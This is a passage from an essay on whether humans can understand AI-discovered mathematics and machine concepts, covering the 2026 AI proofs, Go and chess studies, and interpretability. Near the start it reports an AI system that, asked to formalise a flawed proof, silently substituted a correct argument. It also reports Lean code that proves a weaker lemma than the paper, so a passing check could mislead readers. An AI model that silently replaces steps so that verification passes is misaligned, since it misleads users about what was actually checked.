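Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

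Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about an operation N, which takes the derivative of a function F in a fixed direction. N⁻¹ reverses the operation. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For constants C and K that depend on m but not on F, the two versions are:

- Written paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
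- Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs information about m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs m + 5. The Lean version is therefore weaker, so passing Lean's check doesn't establish the paper's claim. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use substantially different arguments to prove different bounds on a quantity involving pressure.

The theorem doesn't depend on the paper, because the Lean proof is complete without it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written argument is wrong. But mathematicians will learn from the paper, and Lean hasn't checked everything in it. If one of the paper's lemmas were false, people could have a true theorem and a mistaken explanation of why it is true.

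Such mismatches arise because an AI system turning a written proof into Lean code usually keeps revising the code until it compiles. Any valid proof of the theorem will do, so if a written step is wrong or awkward, the system has an incentive to replace it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, but particular passages can be much easier to compare. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma they suspected, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

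Comparing a whole written proof with its Lean version would still be a lot of work. DeDeo and Duede describe a proof of about 13,000 words, with seventeen named results, whose Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Someone would have to work out which parts of the code correspond to each written step, and whether they use the same idea.

### Which human limits does an opaque proof exceed?

A checked proof that nobody understands goes beyond human limits in the fourth sense, and also in the first if nobody had proved the theorem before. Whether it does so in the second or third sense depends on how long people would have needed to find a proof themselves, which checking the proof doesn't show.

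People can understand why a result is true even when a particular proof of it is unreadable. Nobody will read all 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but number theorists have understood why the theorem holds since the 1990s. A new proof might also be hard to read because it lacks useful definitions. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that an AI system may repeat the same pattern many times without naming it, and that a shorter, clearer version of the proof may exist.

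None of this takes a machine beyond human limits in the fifth sense, which requires that people could never understand the result. Even the four-colour theorem, fifty years after its proof, is not a clear example. People may not yet have found the idea that explains it, or perhaps there is no such idea and the theorem holds only because each arrangement on the list happens to work out. If there is no such idea, mathematicians who follow Appel and Haken's strategy already understand as much as any mind could.

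## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show about human reach?

If the central argument is right, people can come to understand any proof a machine finds, given enough time. People can begin to test this because in 2026 AI systems proved hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, including the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao calls turning a correct but opaque result into one people understand "digestion". People digested some of the year's proofs in days but have hardly started on others.

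### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2, apart from some zeros that are easy to find. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), thousands of published results assume that he was right.

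The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains this by pretending that each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x. There should then be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for large n is always less than about

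√n × ln n / (8π)

which is 550 when n is a million.

An earlier AI proof had established a weaker result, that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the error in estimating the number of primes up to n is then at most n^(7/8), compared with n^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, the weaker result allows an error of about 10²¹, or 5%, and the full hypothesis only about 10¹². Aaronson still thinks the weaker result had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

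### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, about primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on. His timeline starts with a related OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends 41 days later.

The proof builds on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a similar but easier problem, showing that certain equations don't have too many solutions. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

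The standard way to detect a polynomial's repeated zeros is to differentiate it. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so mathematicians couldn't apply this method directly to the ordinary primes. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into one with another kind. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum over the primes up to a million would need about a thousand links.

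Alpöge did a good deal of the work himself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints parts of his announcement, in which he described combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Maier concluded three days after the announcement that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

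### Sixteen years of reading

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments, but he published no paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they said they looked forward to others explaining its ideas.

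Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said he expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose someone reads one line of the code every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, without a day off:

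17,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 47,200 hours ≈ 5,900 days ≈ 16 years

One person could therefore read the whole proof in less than a career, whereas Boolos's first-order proof wouldn't fit in the universe. But that reader would understand very little, because by the last file they would have forgotten nearly everything in the first.

Nobody needs to try, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition and a more readable one. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed all of his checks, including runs through six kernels.

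| Version | Lines of Lean | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17 million | 16 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 26 days |

So more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and its length was a poor guide to how difficult the ideas are.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has gone furthest in setting out the details. By 22 November he had written a 265-page draft guide with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader can follow how the argument ends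 but has to take much of the middle on trust.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists other efforts up to the end of November. Rubinstein added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof with links to the lines of code. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths).

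This is fast progress for two weeks, but in late November Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". People who have an outline know which steps the proof takes, but they may still not know why those steps work or whether all of them are needed.

Within ten days, the company Axiom had adapted the method to extend the result to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems. The extension so far depends on three published theorems being correct. Adapting an idea to a new problem is usually a good sign that someone understands it, but Axiom builds AI systems for mathematics, so this may be evidence of what its systems can do rather than what people have learned.

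### How well people understand the other proofs

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how digested they were. Alpöge produced all three with heavy use of AI, two of them with human co-authors.

The AI proof that people digested most fully was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a flow obeying these equations can "blow up", meaning it breaks down after a finite time. They wrote a human-readable paper and formalised the proof in Lean.

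Alpöge and Buckmaster then proved the same thing for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao considers the paper readable only in a technical sense and thinks it needs more work to become a properly written proof. But its strategy is clear to him, and it follows one of the routes experts had expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct an approximate flow that keeps repeating its pattern on a smaller scale, then proved that an exact flow exists close to it.

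A simple case shows how such a flow can blow up. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a copy of a flow at half the size moves twice as fast and goes through its changes in a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second and each later one is a half-size copy, all the cycles together take

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

The flow goes through infinitely many cycles in 4/3 seconds, and its speed doubles in each cycle. A person can grasp this idea in a few minutes, even if the estimates that make it rigorous take months to check.

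OpenAI had announced its own Navier–Stokes blowup in September, but for a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That adds up to about 100 years of running time, so the result may well be one that no single person could find in a lifetime. It isn't clear how independent the discovery was. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

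Tao ranked the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. He expected mathematicians to take some time to digest it, but thought it would help that they could ask a human author questions.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was much easier to understand. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Much faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

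Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core of its method to an internal Claude model working without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow records in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people can quickly understand an idea that a machine found by itself, even when it overturns what most experts in the field assumed.

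### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

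Hardly anyone understood the proofs when they came out. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the race to understand them had only just started. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P equals NP, no feasible method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard methods for many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years, and he published the messages she sent him as she read the paper.

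The proof uses a completely new kind of code, built by a strange recursive construction, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI system. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what a key component was supposed to achieve, it worked out the answer by combining claims from all over the paper.

She did not mean that people could never learn it. Within a day she could outline the construction, compare it with two codes that experts already used, and suggest that a proof with a more natural code might exist. She also thought people had a lot to learn "from the aliens". Few readers are as well prepared as she was, but the central argument requires only that some people understand a result.

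The rest of the release may be harder to understand than the Riemann proof in one respect. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine account according to which most of the results came from a single prompt, so no human author worked through the ideas with the machine. Leech and colleagues add that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. Mathematicians often learn why a proof has its form by hearing which simpler approaches failed, and OpenAI didn't release that information for the other proofs.

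### Why the difficulty may be temporary

The Riemann proof is built largely from human mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a set of conjectured links between number theory and the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres mentions, thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Similarly, Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids grew out of a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). If specialists already understand most of the parts, the remaining task is to understand the new ideas and how everything fits together.

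Mathematicians have also had trouble understanding proofs that people wrote. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the mathematician Peter Scholze was unsure about one of his own, which had so many interacting parts that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head. He asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it. The human-written classification of finite simple groups takes up tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as something no human had fully understood. Axiom formalised it in November 2026 and found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

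Long proofs often become shorter as people find better ideas. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Most mathematicians ignored his argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages, and students now learn it through concepts that neither man had.

Alpöge expects something similar for the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that problems seem really difficult because "our setup is just dumb at the moment". The shortened proof came five days after he predicted a massive simplification. It supports his prediction about the proof's length, but it isn't yet evidence that anyone has found the right concepts.

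The main construction in the Unique Games proof was new, which is a reason not to assume that machines only ever rearrange human mathematics. But people can learn ideas they didn't invent, so the central argument would hold even if every idea in a proof came from a machine.

### Can people keep up?

AI may produce more proofs than people can digest, even if people can digest any one of them. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. AI is also getting faster at the related work of formalising proofs. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, but by November they could do it in 30 hours, about nine times faster.

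Mathematicians have not become nine times faster in two months. Aaronson expects them to take years to distill the Riemann proof, because they "move only at biological speeds", and he wonders how many more such results will arrive in the meantime.

Tao had predicted this problem in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. He said mathematics was moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) lists the stages he distinguished: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it, and making it part of what later generations learn. Tao thought AI was already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, but that the later stages still needed sustained human work.

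In the last stage, which he calls canonicalization and considers the most valuable, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". In the passages McBurnett quotes, he wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever proves a theorem first and more to those who explain it. This would help digestion because it depends partly on how many able people choose to do it.

If proofs arrive faster than people digest them, the backlog grows without limit. Suppose machines produce 400 important results a year, and mathematicians digest 100 a year in order of arrival. After ten years the backlog is 3,000, so a new result has to wait 30 years. After 20 years the backlog is 6,000 and the wait is 60 years. Mathematicians would still reach every result eventually. But they would probably start with the results that interest them most, and then they might never reach some of the others.

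A good concept can make dozens of proofs easy at once, as the concept of a set shortened infinitely many proofs in arithmetic. If the October results share a few new ideas, people may come to understand many of the results together rather than one at a time. They may also find that many aren't worth the effort, as they do with much human mathematics.

AI can also help mathematicians digest proofs. On 20 November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, that claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. One expert had already been reading it for months, but within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil had heard from several people who had found problems with the help of AI models. About ninety people and their coding agents later formalised the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the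 whole claim rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Explaining ideas is a different skill from finding mistakes, and Tao calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because its explanations dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Pavel Etingof, who consults for Anthropic, and Slava Gerovitch, both of MIT, are more hopeful. In an essay McBurnett discusses, they imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people. Even with perfect explanations, people would still have to spend time learning, which no AI system can do for them. Aaronson notes that mathematicians could also leave it to AI to understand and apply new ideas, though he would rather keep human understanding at the centre.

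A growing backlog is therefore a serious problem for mathematics, but it is not a counterexample to the central argument, which is about each discovery taken separately. People who can understand any one discovery may still never get through all of them.

### What would count against the central argument?

The clearest counterevidence would be a correct result that nobody could simplify or teach for a long time. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify, because people have had it for only two weeks and it has already become far shorter. Abel's proof came 25 years after Ruffini's, when few people were working on the problem. A few decades of serious effort by many mathematicians, with AI tutors to answer their questions, would be a much harder test.

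A result would count against the central argument only if it involved an idea that some mind can use and people can't. Lack of progress alone wouldn't show that such an idea exists, because a theorem may have no better explanation than a long list of cases, as is perhaps true of the four-colour theorem.

We could look for signs of such an idea. Suppose an AI system kept proving new theorems with one method and could tell in advance which problems the method would solve, so that it had something more useful than a list of cases. If able mathematicians studied the method for decades, with the machine's best explanations, and still couldn't predict where it would work or apply it themselves, it would be reasonable to suspect a limit of capacity rather than a lack of time, and more so with each decade.

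So far the evidence favours the central argument, but only modestly. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Euler equations, people have readable proofs of results that depended heavily on AI. The least understood results are the newest, or ones that few people have had time to study. But all of these results answer questions that people asked, using concepts that people already had, so they were likely to be among the easiest machine discoveries to understand.

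Within a few years, graduate students could take a course on the Riemann proof and then try to use its chain of theta lifts on a problem they hadn't seen, without a machine's help. If they succeeded, the proof would be as much a part of human mathematics as Abel's.

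## Do machines use concepts that people cannot learn?

An alien concept is one that helps a machine get better results and that people cannot learn. An important one would be the best evidence yet against the central argument. Researchers would have to show that the machine relies on the concept, that the concept improves its results, and that people fail to learn it even when taught well.

Researchers can test whether a machine relies on a concept by changing its internal activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. If a pattern of activity in a chess network represents a vulnerable king, the pattern should appear when a king is vulnerable, and the network should play worse when researchers remove it. If they insert the pattern while the network processes a position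 with a safe king, the network should play as if the king were in danger.

It is much harder to show that people can't learn a concept, because people also fail when the teaching is poor or time is short. Most of the evidence so far comes from board games, where machines have outplayed people for years and researchers can measure whether players improve.

### Move 37

In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which was so strange that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

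Still, people could describe the move in terms they already had, even before they could see why it worked. A commenter in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* points out that it resembles a shoulder hit, a common way of pressing on an opponent's stone from a diagonally neighbouring point. AlphaGo had played it farther from the edge of the board than players normally would.

Professionals soon began to experiment. In comments published by Google DeepMind (2017), the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that AlphaGo made players feel "no move is impossible to play anymore". Ke Jie, then the world's top player, was more pessimistic after losing 3–0 to a later version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Ke was describing what people had not yet learned about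 the game. Whether there were also things they could not learn depended on how much the programs could teach them.

### What Go players learned from machines

Professional Go players learned a good deal from superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program called KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The player's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52% chance when KataGo's gave 55% scored 97. The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

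Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game, and their novel moves improved more than their familiar ones. Before 2016, novel moves, those that created a sequence nobody had played before, scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

Players could have made some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues found that memorising couldn't explain all of it. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point the position is almost always new to the players. The players must have learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions, and that ability is a large part of understanding.

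The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence. Korean players in the army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The article also reports a study in which the improvement levelled off in under two years. Players may have been approaching a limit, or they may just have learned the easiest lessons first.

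Ke's verdict also looks too harsh, at least for the opening. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no major new family of openings appeared. If human ideas about the opening had been completely wrong, we would expect a bigger change.

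The programs are still far stronger than people. Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and says that no person has exceeded 3,900. By the standard rating formula, someone rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 1,600 games. However, the gap is small when measured in moves. Lantz reports in *go lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two games out of three against KataGo when given a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start. Three games are very few, but the result suggests that the gap between the best players and the programs is much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

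Even the remaining gap could come from more calculation rather than from concepts that people lack, because programs examine far more positions than people can. Researchers have to look inside the programs to find out whether they use such concepts.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network still represents many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

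When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, z. One of the layers Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, most of them zero. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. If only two weights were non-zero, say 2 and −1, and the matching numbers were 5 and 4, the score would be 2 × 5 − 1 × 4 = 6.

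To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they took positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search provided the line of play it had chosen in each position, along with worse lines it had rejected. The researchers then looked for a small set of weights such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ comes from the chosen line and zₜ⁻ from a rejected one. The concept is then something the chosen plan has more of, such as space for its pieces. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

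Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games.
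- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction.

Choosing a student removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those left. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would remain after both.

### Teaching the grandmasters

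Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each worked on three or four. They first attempted puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
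| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew every part of this plan, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but they wouldn't normally combine them this way. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles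 beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since it had only four participants. They suggest that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for odd moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped to rule this out, as one did for the student networks. The grandmasters didn't have to explain the concepts, which the researchers found hard to put into words, so the grandmasters may have learned to use the concepts without fully understanding them.

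The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some concepts that only a machine had, but it doesn't show whether they can learn all of them. The teachability filter discards concepts that are hard to convey through examples, and those are the ones most likely to be alien to people. It would also keep a concept that networks could learn from examples but people couldn't. Five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement, but four test puzzles per concept and a few hours of study are far too little to show that a world champion can't learn something.

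### Perfect play without a concept

Chess endgame tables give perfect play that often has no known explanation. To make one, a program lists every possible position with a few pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the player who is mated. It then works backwards. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When the program can't mark any more positions, the rest are draws.

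Tables now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In one of these positions, the fastest forced checkmate takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Strong players can't say what most of these moves are for. The chess writer Tim Krabbé compared playing through a similar ending to being told the meaning of life in Estonian.

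People have learned parts of chess endgame tables. For over a century, chess players believed that a knight could often hold out against two bishops from a particular defensive position. In 1983, tables made by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops win. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote books that turned parts of such tables into advice for players.

A program that looks up moves in the tables isn't using any concept, so the tables don't contain an alien one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, in which a short explanation replaces a long list of observations. If there is no way to work out who wins from anything much shorter than the table, no mind could understand these endings better than we do. But chess programs can play most of them well using neural networks many thousands of times smaller than the tables, so there must be at least some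 patterns to find. Baffling play is therefore weak evidence of an alien concept until researchers know how the machine produces it.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks work by finding the internal causes of what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this work depends on an unproved "no alien concepts" conjecture, that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They restate it as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which has two forms:

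- **Strong:** people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class".
- **Weak:** people can understand most of it.

For both forms, Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have enough time, concise explanations, and aids such as external memory. They also assume that minds fall into classes according to the complexity of the explanations they can handle, much as Deutsch thinks all universal explainers have the same reach. They don't define these classes, say how to measure "most", or argue that either form is true, leaving all of this to future work.

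Until someone defines the classes, the strong form is almost impossible to refute, because whenever people failed to understand a mind, supporters could say it belonged to a higher class. The weak form is easier to test but implies much less. If a network and a grandmaster choose the same move 90% of the time, the network's whole advantage comes from the other 10%, so an explanation could cover most of the network's behaviour and miss everything that makes it better than people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that any machine knowledge can become human knowledge, but for that, something close to the strong form would have to be true.

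The principle also differs from the central argument in that it concerns how a machine works rather than what it finds. A machine might use an alien concept to find a short proof that people could easily follow. The strong form would then be false, but the discovery would still be within human reach.

### Xeno-representations

*Xeno-Interpretability* argues that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and calls these distinctions xeno-representations.

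Part of the case in *Xeno-Interpretability* is mathematical. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions fit in a single numbered list. An infinite set of internal states has more properties than any numbered list can hold, so most of those properties have no description. This is true, but it doesn't show that machines use any of them. A network's program and weights are a finite text that describes every distinction the network can make. No computer could use a property that has no finite description. The paper accepts that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

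Most methods for finding concepts in a model start with something people can name, such as truthfulness or refusal, and search for it. They may find many of these concepts without revealing what others the model uses. The discovery of human chess concepts in AlphaZero is therefore limited evidence that machines think as we do.

Researchers can also study a representation before they know what it means. They can find where it occurs, strengthen or remove it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. So they could show that a machine relies on a concept, and gets better results by using it, before anyone tried to teach the concept to people.

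But people may be able to learn a distinction for which they have no concept today. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has just "blue". English speakers can learn the difference in a minute. A xeno-representation might be just as learnable, in which case it would show only a limit of knowledge. To show a limit of capacity, researchers would have to try to teach it to people and fail.

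### How much of a language model fits into words?

*Xeno-Interpretability* describes some recent methods intended to measure how much of a language model's internal activity can be put into words. One of these, a natural language autoencoder, has two parts. The first describes a pattern of activity inside the model in ordinary words, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt pattern is to the original, the more the description has captured.

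When a copy is poor, the missing part could be noise or tedious detail rather than a concept people cannot learn. A copy can also be good even if people don't understand the pattern, because the two parts might learn to pass information through odd word choices that mean nothing to a human reader.

A second method, the Jacobian lens, finds patterns that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call these representations J-space, and J-space makes up only part of the model's internal activity. So much of what happens inside a language model may never be in a form that the model could report. But people can't report how they recognise a face either, and that doesn't mean face recognition is beyond human understanding. These methods may help researchers choose which representations to try to teach, but they can't show which ones people would be unable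 to learn.

### A mind without a self

Perhaps we could describe how a machine's mind might differ in quality from ours even if we haven't found such a mind. Shanahan (2012) attempts this in *Satori Before Singularity*, where he considers an artificial mind that nobody could create just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous.

Shanahan thinks human minds have a built-in habit of treating the self as something separate from the world. Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything is an illusion. The self then appears to be the only certain thing, and people start asking how it could fit into a physical world. McGinn thinks they can't answer because they are unable to form the right concept, but Shanahan blames the habit. A "post-reflective" mind would have faced these questions and stopped feeling that they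 needed an answer.

To show how such a mind might arise, Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell. In it, creatures regularly split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories each time. Between these events they have long enough to think and do science. If one of them doubted everything, it would have little reason to conclude "I think, therefore I am", because there would be no lasting "I". It might conclude only that there is thought. AI systems could split and merge like this fairly easily, since they can copy and combine digital memories.

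Understanding this description doesn't by itself let us understand everything such a mind understands. We can also describe a mind that considers twenty connected ideas at once, but we still wouldn't understand what it understood.

In this case, though, there may be little that people can't understand. Shanahan's post-reflective mind has stopped wanting a theory of consciousness, rather than found one that we lack, and readers can follow his reasons for thinking this an improvement. Most people can't stop wanting one, although he allows that a few might after decades of mental training. The difference is more like the one between us and a bat than the one between a chimpanzee and a physicist. It could matter a great deal to such a mind, but it gives us no reason to expect discoveries that people could never understand.

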